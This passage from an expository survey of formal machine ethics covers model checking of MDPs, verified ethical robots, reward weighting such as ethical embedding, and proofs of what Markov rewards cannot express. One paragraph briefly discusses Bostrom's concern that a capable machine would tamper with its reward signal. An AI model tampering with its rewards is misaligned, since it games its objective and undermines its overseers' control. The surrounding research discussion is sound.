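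A second operator, R, does the same for rewards. It can cover the total over a number of steps, the reward at a particular step, or the total until some event. In the insulin case, the lowest and highest expected numbers of deaths over two steps are the 0.5 and 0.84 found earlier. The "until" version is easy to misuse, because a history in which the event never happens counts as having an infinite total. For example, the expected number of deaths until Hal is dead is infinite, since Hal has at least a 0.16 chance of surviving whatever he does.

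### How value iteration finds the answers

The chance that Hal survives is 1 minus the chance that he ever dies, so his highest chance of survival is 1 minus his lowest chance of death. Value iteration finds the lowest chance of death with a version of the Bellman equation that has no rewards in it. Every state in which Hal is dead gets the value 1, and every other state starts at 0. States in which he is safe for good keep the 0. For the rest, the program repeatedly applies

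$$x_s^{n} = \min_{a \in A} \sum_{s' \in S} P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'}^{n-1},$$

where $x_s^n$ is the value of state $s$ after $n$ rounds. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest chance of death. Only two states in the insulin case need any work, the start and the state in which Hal has survived one hour:

| Round | Lowest chance of death, at the start | Lowest, after one hour | Highest chance of death, at the start | Highest, after one hour |
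|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.6 |

In the second round, the highest value for waiting at the start is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, because the calculation now includes how badly the second hour can go. The lowest value for waiting is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70, and taking the insulin gives 0.25, so the minimum stays at 0.25. Nothing changes in the third round, so the program stops.

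The values in the insulin case settle exactly because the case ends after two hours. In models that can run indefinitely, the values may only approach the answer, so the program usually stops when no value has changed by more than some small amount in the last round. Forejt and colleagues warn that the result can still be off by more than that amount. In one of their examples, a system can try a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1 and otherwise allows another try. It can also use a risky procedure that succeeds or fails with equal probability. The best policy is to use the safe procedure every time, which eventually succeeds with probability 0.75. With a stopping limit of 0.001, value iteration returns 0.74849, which is off by about 0.0015.

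After $n$ rounds the program has counted only the histories that reach the target within $n$ steps, so its estimate approaches the true probability from below. This matters in ethical applications because, if the target is a harm, the system will look slightly safer than it is. Linear programming, which solves all the equations together, can give exact answers but becomes impractical for large models.

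A program can find out whether a probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1 without this arithmetic, because it only has to check which transitions are possible. For example, Carla can't die if Hal never takes her insulin, and this remains true if the modeller's guess of 0.15 should have been 0.3. The objection that the numbers are guesses therefore applies much less to conclusions of this kind.

### Checking one policy, checking all of them, and finding one

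If a machine's policy is fixed, each question has a single answer rather than a range. For example, if a household robot always waits an hour and then fetches Carla's insulin, Hal's chance of survival is 0.30 and Carla's risk is 0.10.

If the policy has not been chosen, the user can verify all policies or synthesise one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that these two tasks share most of their computation. To verify that every policy keeps a risk below a limit, the software computes the highest possible risk. To synthesise a policy that does so, it computes the lowest possible risk and finds the actions that achieve it. The policy that gives Hal the best chance of survival is to take the insulin at once, and the policy that gives Carla the best chance is to wait throughout.

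The best values for two properties may therefore be impossible to achieve together. Suppose Hal's chance of survival must be at least 0.7 and Carla's at least 0.9. Some policies meet the first requirement and others meet the second, but none meets both. A user who checks the requirements one at a time will still get "yes" twice. Joining the checks with "and" in PCTL doesn't help, because each P operator ranges over the policies separately. The user needs a multi-objective MDP, in which the software looks for one policy that meets all the requirements.

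Deadlines also affect which policies the software has to consider. Without a time limit, some policy that depends only on the present state will achieve the highest or lowest probability of reaching a target, but with a limit, the best action may also depend on how much time is left. In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot on a grid has three moves to reach a goal. In one square, it should go east if it has two moves left, which gives it a 0.9 chance of arriving, but west if it has only one, because going east can no longer get it there in time. The insulin program avoids this by including the hour in the state.

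### The robot, the hole and the two "humans"

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied these methods to a robot that tries to stop people from falling into a hole. The robot came from earlier experiments by Winfield and others with small, simple robots called e-pucks. In those experiments, one e-puck headed for a target while others, standing in for humans, moved towards the hole. The first could save them by getting in their way, because they were programmed to turn aside when a collision was likely.

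The robot's ethical component is called a consequence engine. It simulates each action the robot could take next, predicts what will happen to the robot and to the humans, and passes on only the least harmful actions. Winfield's group suggested scoring 0 for someone who is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The robot should normally avoid colliding with people, but this scoring allows a collision if the alternative is a fall.

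Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in a form that software could check. Their version ranks humans above the robot. It adds up the predicted harm to humans for each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. Among these, it keeps the ones with the lowest harm to the robot, so no benefit to the robot can make up for additional harm to a human. From the remaining actions, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

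The new version used a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and the two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The engine predicted a fall if the robot's path crossed the hole, and a collision if it crossed a human. It also predicted that any human standing next to the hole would fall in.

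The group did the checking in two stages, starting with AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). This tool runs an agent's actual program through every course it could take. With it, the group proved that the robot always reaches its target. They couldn't prove that the humans never fall, because that was false. Sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the human in danger, and the robot couldn't get past without falling in. They did prove a weaker property for each human. If the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that the human has fallen in. This theorem is about the robot's beliefs, so whether it matches what happens to the human depends on the accuracy of the robot's sensors.

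They then exported the model to PRISM to calculate probabilities. One human never falls. The other falls with probability 0.71875, or 23/32, a fraction that fits a model where every random event is a coin toss. The program had already fixed the robot's choices, so PRISM had only one policy to check and one probability to find for each human.

This large difference between two people whom the engine treats as equals came from the robot's first move. The robot couldn't reach its goal in one step, and neither human was in danger until they had moved at least once. The engine therefore had no reason to prefer one safe move to another, so it chose by distance to the goal. The robot always went to the same far corner, which put the hole between it and the second human. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among safe squares equally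 close to the goal. The rule for choosing between such squares largely determined who was at risk, although nobody had thought of it as an ethical decision.

The engine couldn't have predicted this because it simulates only one action ahead. Synthesis could remedy this. A designer would leave the robot's moves open and use PRISM to compute the lowest probability that anyone falls, which would also show how much of the 0.71875 was avoidable.

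The physical trials had quite different results. With one human, the e-puck succeeded every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. On the grid, at least one human always survives, and both do with probability 0.28. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the cruder environment of the model, in which the robot can cross the grid in a single step. The humans on the grid also hesitated at random, whereas the e-pucks standing in for them in the trials moved steadily towards the hole, and small variations in their starting times and directions decided whether the robot could reach them. The rescuing e-puck chose its actions by a weighted sum of danger and distance, whereas the model used a strict ranking. Because of these differences, neither set of figures can be used to test the other, and the exact probabilities from a crude model can predict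 a real robot's behaviour much less well than rough frequencies from a few trials.

### Checking the ethical component by itself

Because the grid was artificial, the group also checked the engine without it. They gave the engine four abstract actions and assigned each action a random subset of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, and robot in a collision. Each action can have any of 16 sets of outcomes, and AJPF explored all 65,536 combinations for the four actions.

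The check proved that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action. Similarly, if it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, it predicts that every alternative will leave a human or the robot in the hole or involve a human in a collision. The engine therefore follows the intended priorities whatever the simulator predicts. This result is stronger than the one about the grid because it doesn't depend on any particular environment, but it doesn't show whether the predictions are right.

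It also doesn't show whether the priorities are right. Dennis and colleagues admit that their language can't express some reasonable ones. For example, it can't express a rule that a robot may come slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction, because the human's interest always comes first, however small. It also can't express that the same outcome is worse in one context than in another.

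### What should be proved about an ethical machine

Proving that a machine always does the right thing requires a formal statement of what is right, and people disagree about that. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), Dennis and Fisher propose two kinds of property that can be checked despite the disagreement.

One kind of check concerns the implementation, and tests whether the machine always chooses the option that is least bad according to a given ethical theory. The check of the consequence engine by itself was of this kind. So was a later check using Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. In that check, a robot had to decide how to intercept a person walking towards danger. AJPF tried every way in which two or three candidate tasks could compare under each law, and confirmed that the robot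 breaks the third law only when all the alternatives break the first or second. This result doesn't show that Asimov's laws are good, and Dennis and Fisher chose them only as a test case with well-known defects.

The other kind of property concerns the rules themselves, which developers test against situations where the right answer is fairly clear. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, did this for an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its rules, from most to least serious, are not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage itself and not to damage property. The available landing sites may include an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The check covered every combination of these sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road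 only if there is no empty field. The researchers also proved that their agent picks the plan it believes is the most ethical of those available.

Dennis and Fisher use a mistake of their own to argue that the second kind of check is necessary even if the people affected have read the rules and approved them. They were working on a smart home that could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad results, which, among other things, forbids using a bad result as the means to a good one. The model gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity.

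When a fire broke out at night, the system refused to evacuate the house. People needed light to find their way out, so the lights were a means to their safety. Because the lights had a negative value, the principle ruled them out, even though the total value of evacuating was +9. Every line of the model looked sensible and the software applied the principle correctly, so a check of the implementation would have found nothing wrong. Checking that the house always evacuates in a fire, whatever else is going on, exposed the problem.

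The developers couldn't agree on how to repair the model. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect of the rescue instead of a means to it. This would work, but it is slightly worrying that the verdict depends on where in a chain of causes the modeller attaches a −1. The episode is good evidence for testing rules against scenarios, but a test can only catch errors in situations that somebody has thought to include, as with the SLEEC rules.

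### The cost of checking

Checking a fully written-out model is efficient in theory. Forejt and colleagues state that the time to check a PCTL property is polynomial in the size of the model, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. They measure size by the total number of choices across all the states. The time also grows in proportion to the length of the property, if any step limits in it are small. For properties in linear temporal logic, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the property's length.

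Actual running times also depend on how quickly the values settle. In tests by Forejt and colleagues, value iteration took 825 rounds and 2.3 seconds on a model of a wireless network with 1.6 million states. On a model of a consensus protocol with only 166,000 states, it took 90,861 rounds and over ten minutes.

The more serious difficulty is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. The insulin program has one variable with three values and another with six, giving 18 combinations, of which 13 can occur. Each added yes-or-no fact, such as whether Hal has made a promise or whether Carla is at home, can double the number. Thirty such facts would make the program only a page or two longer but allow about 19 billion combinations.

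Time that is polynomial in the number of states can still be exponential in the length of a short program that describes them. The polynomial result is therefore compatible with *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023), which describes finite MDPs as generally intractable. The results it cites range from very easy to extremely hard, depending on factors such as the type of policy and how the problem is represented.

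Hidden states make the problem harder even for models that are written out in full, because the number of possible observation sequences grows exponentially with time. Finding the best policy over a fixed horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them.

### The complexity of moral theories

Stenseke asks how much computation moral theories require. For consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, he begins with a machine that can look up the value of any outcome in a single step. The machine can easily find the best single action by checking each one once. Finding the best combination of actions is much harder, because two actions may have a joint effect that neither has alone. With four possible actions there are 15 combinations to look up, or 64 if order matters. With twenty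 there are about a million, or more than six quintillion if order matters. If each combination can have any value, the machine must check them all to be sure of finding the best, so this result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

Real machines also have to predict the outcomes. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, with probabilities attached. Calculating exact probabilities in such a network is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them. Stenseke assumes that P ≠ NP, a widely believed but unproved conjecture which would mean that no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time.

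Rules seem to need much less computation to check than outcomes do. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and others on judging whether a given plan is permissible. Checking a plan against a deontological rule about actions takes time proportional to the plan's length, since it only requires reading through the plan for forbidden steps. The utilitarian version is PSPACE-complete, because a plan is acceptable only if no other plan would turn out better. In the insulin case, a policy can be checked for theft on its own, but checking that it minimises deaths requires comparing it with the other policies.

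Much of this advantage disappears if the machine has to recognise when a rule applies. "Do not harm others" is fairly easy to apply to a car, where it mostly means not hitting anyone. For a classroom robot, it covers an open-ended range of things it might do or say. A machine can follow a rule quickly if its designers have already worked out what the rule requires in each situation, but then the designers have done part of the computation. Stenseke finds a similar problem for virtue ethics, which he treats as learning from experience. No learning method does well on every possible task, so designers have to build in assumptions about what is morally relevant.

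Stenseke concludes from these results that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is right if "perfect" means finding the best action in every possible situation within a reasonable time. But hardness results concern the worst cases of a general problem, and Stenseke notes that they matter little when the inputs are small. Hal's problem has 13 states, and a person can solve it on paper. A care robot with a limited set of tasks might also be simple enough for software to check if its designers keep the number of variables down, but they would then have to decide which morally relevant facts to leave out.

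## Moral value as reward

The simplest way to put ethics into an MDP is to count moral harm in the same reward that measures how well the machine does its job. In the insulin case, each death counts as −10. Nothing else in the model has to change, and the usual algorithms still solve it.

Besides flexibility, Abel and colleagues gave two arguments for this approach in 2016. The first is that when a machine can observe the full state, known algorithms learn nearly optimal behaviour after a number of interactions that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This is less helpful for their own model, where the machine can't observe the correct ethical standard, which makes learning and planning harder. The second argument responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a sufficiently intelligent machine would tamper with its reward signal. Abel and colleagues reply that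 this applies only to a machine that tries to maximise the rewards it observes. A machine that has access to its reward function uses that function to evaluate its plans, so it gains nothing by changing the rewards it will observe later. The reply works for machines that plan from a written model, as in the insulin case, but not for those that learn from a stream of rewards.

### Exchange rates

A single reward puts all outcomes on one scale, including those of the machine's ordinary work. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death, and a certain injury is as bad as a 10% chance of death. Suppose that a delivery robot also receives +1 for each parcel. Its designer has then made one death equal to 100 parcels, perhaps without noticing. If each delivery has a 1 in 200 chance of killing someone, the robot gains 1 and loses 0.5 on average, so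 it keeps delivering. After 1,000 parcels, it has killed five people on average and is 500 points ahead.

Programmers usually set rewards and penalties by trial and error. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, point to driverless-car projects whose penalties for a collision range from −10 to −1000. They propose taking the numbers from mathematical models that experts in the field already use. In one of their tests, a drone carries emergency aid across a disaster area, and the reward for each place is the predicted number of lives lost multiplied by the predicted number of lives affected and the predicted cost of the damage. Rewards built this way performed better and more consistently than hand-set ones. But they still trade lives against property, because multiplying the predictions means that doubling the property damage raises a place's priority exactly as much as doubling the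 deaths.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue that maximizing expected reward sometimes gives the wrong choice, whatever values are assigned. Their hospital robot can resuscitate the patient in front of it, but it will then lack the power to get back to its charging station. If a resuscitation is worth 100, and charging now would let the robot help two later patients who will each need it with probability 0.8, then charging is worth 160 and staying is worth 100. Raising the value of a resuscitation to 1,000 doesn't change which option scores higher, because both figures rise tenfold. Baum and colleagues think the robot should stay, if only because nobody would trust a robot that abandoned a dying patient.

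They assign utilities to states of the world. A designer could instead penalize the act of leaving a patient, and a penalty above 60 would keep the robot in the room. But with four later patients instead of two, charging would be worth 320 and the robot would leave again.

### Keeping the rewards apart

A multi-objective MDP replaces the single reward with a list, $\mathbf{R} = (R_1, \dots, R_n)$, so each policy has a separate expected value for each objective. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many systems had this form, with an ethical reward alongside rewards for goals such as profit or efficiency.

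One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is undominated if no other policy dominates it. If the two objectives in the insulin case are Hal's survival and Carla's, all three policies are undominated, because each step that makes Hal safer makes Carla less safe. Discarding dominated policies removes clear mistakes, but it doesn't settle how to weigh Hal's safety against Carla's.

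A common next step is to weight each objective and add up the results. If Hal's death has weight 1 and Carla's has weight $c$, the weighted sum is $0.25 + 0.25c$ for taking the insulin at once and 0.84 for waiting throughout. Hal should therefore take it at once if $c$ is below 2.36 and wait throughout if $c$ is above. Waiting an hour and then taking it is not best for any value of $c$, although no other policy on the list dominates it. It is therefore outside the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for some choice of weights.

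If Hal may choose at random, the middle policy should be removed from the list. Suppose he takes the insulin at once with probability 0.3 and otherwise waits throughout. His risk of death is then 0.663 and Carla's is 0.075, compared with 0.70 and 0.10 under the middle policy. Kolker and colleagues rule out random choice, and one drawback is that the middle policy stays on the list even though it is worse for both people than the random one.

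### Ethical embedding

If a machine should never trade its ethical objective for its own, a designer can look for a weight large enough to make such trades unprofitable. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, call this ethical embedding and prove when it works. Their model has three rewards:

- $R_0$ is the individual reward, for doing the job.
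- $R_N$ is the normative reward. It is zero or negative and punishes breaches of requirements.
- $R_E$ is the evaluative reward. It is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy actions.

The last two are separate so that a machine can't make up for breaking rules by piling up good deeds. A policy $\pi$ is ethical if no policy has a higher expected value on either of them:

$$V_N^{\pi} = \max_{\pi'} V_N^{\pi'} \quad \text{and} \quad V_E^{\pi} = \max_{\pi'} V_E^{\pi'}.$$

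An ethical-optimal policy has the highest $V_0$ among the ethical policies. The aim is to find a weight $w$ such that every policy optimal for the single reward $R_0 + w(R_N + R_E)$ is also ethical-optimal.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy does. There are finitely many policies that don't choose at random, and each unethical one falls short of the ethical ones by some fixed amount in $V_N + V_E$. Raising $w$ makes that shortfall more expensive, while whatever the policy gains in $V_0$ stays the same. Every unethical policy therefore has a weight beyond which it loses, and the largest of these weights is enough to defeat them all. Writing $V_M$ for $V_N + V_E$ and a star for the values of an ethical-optimal policy, the condition for each unethical policy $\pi$ is

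$$w > \frac{V_0^{\pi} - V_0^{*}}{V_M^{*} - V_M^{\pi}}.$$

Checking every policy would take too long, so the algorithm first computes the part of the convex hull in which both ethical rewards have the same weight. It then picks out the ethical-optimal policies and solves the remaining inequalities for $w$.

They illustrate the method with a small game in which litter blocks an agent's way. The agent loses 1 point per step and gets 20 at its goal. Throwing the litter at another agent costs 10 on the normative reward, and putting it in the bin earns 10 on the evaluative one. Three policies are in the relevant part of the hull:

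| Policy | $V_0$ | $V_N$ | $V_E$ | Best when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the litter at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Leave the other agent alone but don't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put the litter in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

With a weight of 0.71, an agent that learned by trial and error did learn to use the bin.

The insulin case needs only one ethical reward, a penalty of $w$ for theft. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) restates the theorem in this simpler form. Hal steals with probability 1 if he takes the insulin at once, and with probability 0.4 if he waits an hour first, because he may die before he can take it.

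| Policy | Value | $w = 0$ | $w = 2$ | $w = 3.4$ | $w = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take at once | $-5 - w$ | −5 | −7 | −8.4 | −10 |
| Wait an hour, then take | $-8 - 0.4w$ | −8 | −8.8 | −9.36 | −10 |
| Wait throughout | −8.4 | −8.4 | −8.4 | −8.4 | −8.4 |

Waiting throughout becomes the only optimal policy once $w$ exceeds 3.4. A death counts as −10, so a penalty worth about a third of a death is enough to stop Hal from stealing. A penalty this low can act as an absolute prohibition here because stealing saves only 0.34 of a life on average.

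The weight therefore depends on the situation. If Hal's hourly risk were 0.9, the threshold would be 4.9, and a machine with a weight of 3.5 would steal. The weight also depends on which states the designer wants to cover. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require the ethical policy to earn the most reward from every state, including states a well-behaved machine would rarely reach. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, tested the method on a delivery robot that has to cross a bridge without pushing people into the river and rescue anyone who falls in. A weight of 0.53 was enough from the starting state, but covering all states required a weight of 3.56.

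A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes an ethical policy exists. Suppose theft breaks a norm and saving Hal's life is praiseworthy. Waiting throughout maximizes the normative reward, while taking the insulin at once maximizes the evaluative reward. No policy maximizes both, so none counts as ethical and the theorem doesn't apply. The guarantee therefore covers conflicts between ethics and self-interest, but not moral dilemmas.

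The definition is also very strict about risk. If each delivery a robot makes is worth 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a norm, with a penalty of 1, the robot's only ethical policy is to stay in the depot. Enforcing this policy requires a weight of more than a million on the penalty.

Dargasz argues that rewards fit most naturally with consequentialism, because they score actions by their outcomes. The theft penalty is a partial exception, since it applies to the act whatever follows. But a machine with this penalty would still steal once today to avoid stealing twice tomorrow, which is not how most deontologists understand a prohibition. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) later extended the method to several agents that learn together.

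### The Ethical MDP

Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, avoid choosing a weight between good and harm. In their model, the designer lists moral values and marks each as positive (such as honesty), negative (such as greed) or neutral. Every transition then promotes each value, demotes it or leaves it alone. This gives four totals:

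| | Promoted | Demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive value | Good caused | Good undone |
| Negative value | Harm caused | Harm repaired |

The machine first looks for the policies that do the least harm. Among those, it chooses the ones that do the most good, so it can't use harm as a means to a greater good. With $h$ for expected harm caused and $r$ for expected harm repaired, the first step minimises

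$$h - r + \varepsilon r, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1.$$

Because of the last term, repairing a harm never cancels it completely. Without that term, breaking a neighbour's window and then mending it would rank the same as leaving the window alone.

Stojanovski and colleagues compare three policies. Red causes 3 units of good and 2 of harm. Green causes 2 of good and 2 of harm, but repairs 1 unit of that harm. Blue causes 2 of good and 1 of harm. The harm scores are 2 for red, $1 + \varepsilon$ for green and 1 for blue, so blue is best and red is worst, even though red does the most good.

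Because the model treats all values as equally important, its decisions depend heavily on how the list of values is worded. Suppose Hal's designer lists "life" as a positive value and "theft" as a negative one. Taking the insulin causes harm and waiting causes none, so Hal waits. Now suppose the designer lists "loss of life" as negative and "respect for property" as positive. Theft then counts only as a loss of good, while deaths count as harm, so Hal takes the insulin at once. The two lists express much the same concerns, but because the model puts harm first, it gives priority to whichever concern the designer happened to phrase negatively.

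Stojanovski and colleagues left values of unequal rank to future work, and no direct successor to their model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. In related work, Kolker and colleagues cite the Ethical MDP, but their planner compares whole moral theories. *MoralityGym* (2026) is a benchmark for hierarchical moral alignment in agents that make sequences of decisions.

### Measuring harm separately in a driverless car

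In *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, De Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020) calculate harm separately from the reward. Their simulated car normally follows an MDP whose reward covers progress along the route, traffic rules and distance from other road users. It switches to calculating harm only if every available action leads to a collision. The harm to a road user is the change in that person's or vehicle's velocity in the collision, multiplied by a factor for physical vulnerability. An action's expected harm to each road user is the average harm over the action's possible results.

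The car can then choose between actions in three ways:

- The contractarian rule, based on the philosopher John Rawls, starts from the action that spreads expected harm most equally. It then reduces the largest individual harm as far as it can without making anyone else worse off than under that action.
- The utilitarian rule minimises total expected harm.
- The egalitarian rule also minimises a total, but it weights each person's harm by how unequal the distribution is.

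In the test, two pedestrians step into the road, the car swerves into the opposite lane, and an oncoming vehicle suddenly appears in front of it. The car hits a pedestrian under all three rules:

| Rule | Choice | Harm to the car | First pedestrian | Second pedestrian | Oncoming vehicle | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractarian | Keep speed | 0.38 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 0.73 | 4 m/s |
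| Utilitarian | Slow down | 0.36 | 3.90 | 0 | 0.69 | 3.1 m/s |
| Egalitarian | Speed up | 0.43 | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.82 | 4.5 m/s |

By these figures, the utilitarian choice is better for all four road users than the other two. The two rules based on equality selected dominated options, in which the second pedestrian shares the danger and nobody gains. De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that the egalitarian rule did worst and suggest that a different formula might help. A simple fix would be to discard dominated options before applying any fairness rule.

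The numbers are rough. At the low speeds of these collisions, the available fatality data showed no difference between pedestrians and cars, so the study set everyone's vulnerability to 1. It also ignored how many people were in each vehicle. The strongest braking among the actions listed for the dilemma was 1 m/s², much gentler than a real car's emergency braking, so the dilemma may arise partly because harder braking was not an option.

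The ordinary reward also mattered more morally than its separation from harm suggests. In one run without a staged dilemma, the car, which was planning only two seconds ahead, pulled out to avoid a pedestrian, couldn't complete the manoeuvre and hit a wall. Adding one more planning step solved the problem but raised the computing time from 60 seconds to 802. A car's chance of facing a dilemma depends on design choices such as how far ahead it plans, which the harm calculation doesn't include.

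### What a reward cannot express

Some moral requirements can't be expressed by any reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories, and proved that each kind includes tasks that no such reward can express.

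Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that use each action in exactly one state. The mirror image of this task is a familiar moral requirement, equal treatment. Suppose that a care robot visits Ann and then Ben, and can make each visit short or long. Two short visits are acceptable and so are two long ones, but treating the patients differently is not. Let $a_s$ and $a_l$ be the rewards for a short and a long visit to Ann, and $b_s$ and $b_l$ the same for Ben. The totals are:

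- Acceptable: $a_s + b_s$ and $a_l + b_l$.
- Unacceptable: $a_s + b_l$ and $a_l + b_s$.

The two acceptable totals add up to $a_s + a_l + b_s + b_l$, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals can't both be higher than the unacceptable ones. Discounting Ben's visit doesn't change this.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel, Dabney and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments and found that in nearly every setting some of these sets had no matching reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, so a designer can check a task in advance, at least for a small model. But even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

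Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more specific results about three kinds of task. For multi-objective tasks, a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a fixed weighting of the objectives. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out giving one objective strict priority over another, judging a policy by the objective on which it does worst, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum for another.

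This is compatible with ethical embedding, which uses a weight to give ethics strict priority, because embedding only has to put the right policy at the top, while Skalse and Abate ask for the whole ranking. Suppose that avoiding theft has strict priority over saving lives. Waiting an hour and then taking the insulin leads to theft with probability 0.4 and to 0.8 expected deaths. Taking it at once with probability 0.41, and otherwise waiting throughout, leads to 0.70 expected deaths. Under strict priority, the first policy is better because theft is slightly less likely, but a reward ranks it higher only if the penalty for theft is above 99. If the second policy's probability of theft is 0.401, the penalty has to be above 963. However large the penalty is, some pair of policies will be in the wrong order.

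Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank all policies correctly because machines in complicated environments rarely find the best one. If only the best policy matters, the limitation mostly disappears. They show that every policy that depends only on the state and doesn't choose at random has a reward that makes it optimal.

Their second result concerns attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, or might think that two deaths together are more than twice as bad as one. A natural way to model this is to apply a curved function to the total reward of a history. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, no new reward can reproduce the effect of that function. If two rewards rank every conceivable history in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals differ only by a constant and a change of scale. A cautious agent's choice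 may depend on how much it has already gained or lost, but an ordinary reward does not depend on that.

The third kind of task is modal: it concerns what could happen as well as what does. One example is "you should always be able to return to the start". A moral example is that a care robot must never leave its user unable to call for help, even if no emergency occurs. In any one environment, a designer can work out which states break the rule and penalise them. But if the modal part makes a real difference, no single reward expresses the rule in every environment. For example, a reward written for a flat with two telephones may fail in a flat with one.

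### Adding the past to the state

An obvious reply to these results is that the fault lies in the state, not the reward. If the state includes everything that matters morally, such as Hal's promise to Carla, the reward can depend on it. Equal treatment, for example, is easy to reward. When the robot reaches Ben, the state includes how long it spent with Ann, and the robot earns 1 if the two visits are equally long.

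The reply is correct for requirements that concern a single history. In the extreme case, the state records everything that has happened, and the reward at the end can be any function of the whole history. The insulin program already works this way, because its states include the hour, so each can arise in only one way. A designer who thinks two deaths are three times as bad as one can count that result as −30. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this exception for models shaped like a tree, but object that writing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward won't carry over to another. Abel, Dabney and colleagues add that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. A short summary of the history is often enough, as with a promise, but the designer has to know in advance which facts to keep.

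In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested a version of this idea in Craftax, a survival game. In one task, the agents could farm for food but scored more by killing harmless animals. An agent with no ethical penalty killed at least one animal in 95% of its games. The aim was to limit each game to one killing. An ordinary fixed penalty can't express this limit, because one killing in every game and ten killings in every tenth game have the same average.

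Singh and colleagues gave the agent a running record of its game score and its killings. They then defined the worth of a whole game with score $G$ and $v$ killings as

$$u(G, v) = \sigma\big(12\,(1.5 - v)\big)\,G - v,$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth switch that is close to 1 for positive inputs and close to 0 for negative ones. The score counts almost fully after one killing and hardly at all after two. The reward at each step is the change in $u$ since the previous step, so the rewards in a game add up to $u$ for the game as a whole.

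They compared this with a fixed penalty and with a penalty that adjusted itself during training to keep the average number of killings down. Each agent played about 2,400 games:

| Method | Average score | Games with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the whole game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Self-adjusting penalty | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
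| Fixed penalty | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Agents with the limit scored no lower than agents with the self-adjusting penalty. In a second task, where agents had to limit how much wood they cut, agents using the new method broke the limit in 10% of games, compared with 55% for those using the self-adjusting penalty. These results come from one game with three training runs per method, but they agree with the theory. The agent with the new reward still killed an animal in about half of its games, because the limit allowed one. As with a penalty, someone has to choose the limit.

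Singh and colleagues also gave the running record to an agent that still had a fixed penalty. In its worst tenth of games, this agent killed 1.12 animals on average, compared with 1.18 for an agent with a similar score and no record. Adding information to the state therefore has little effect unless the designer also changes the reward to use it.

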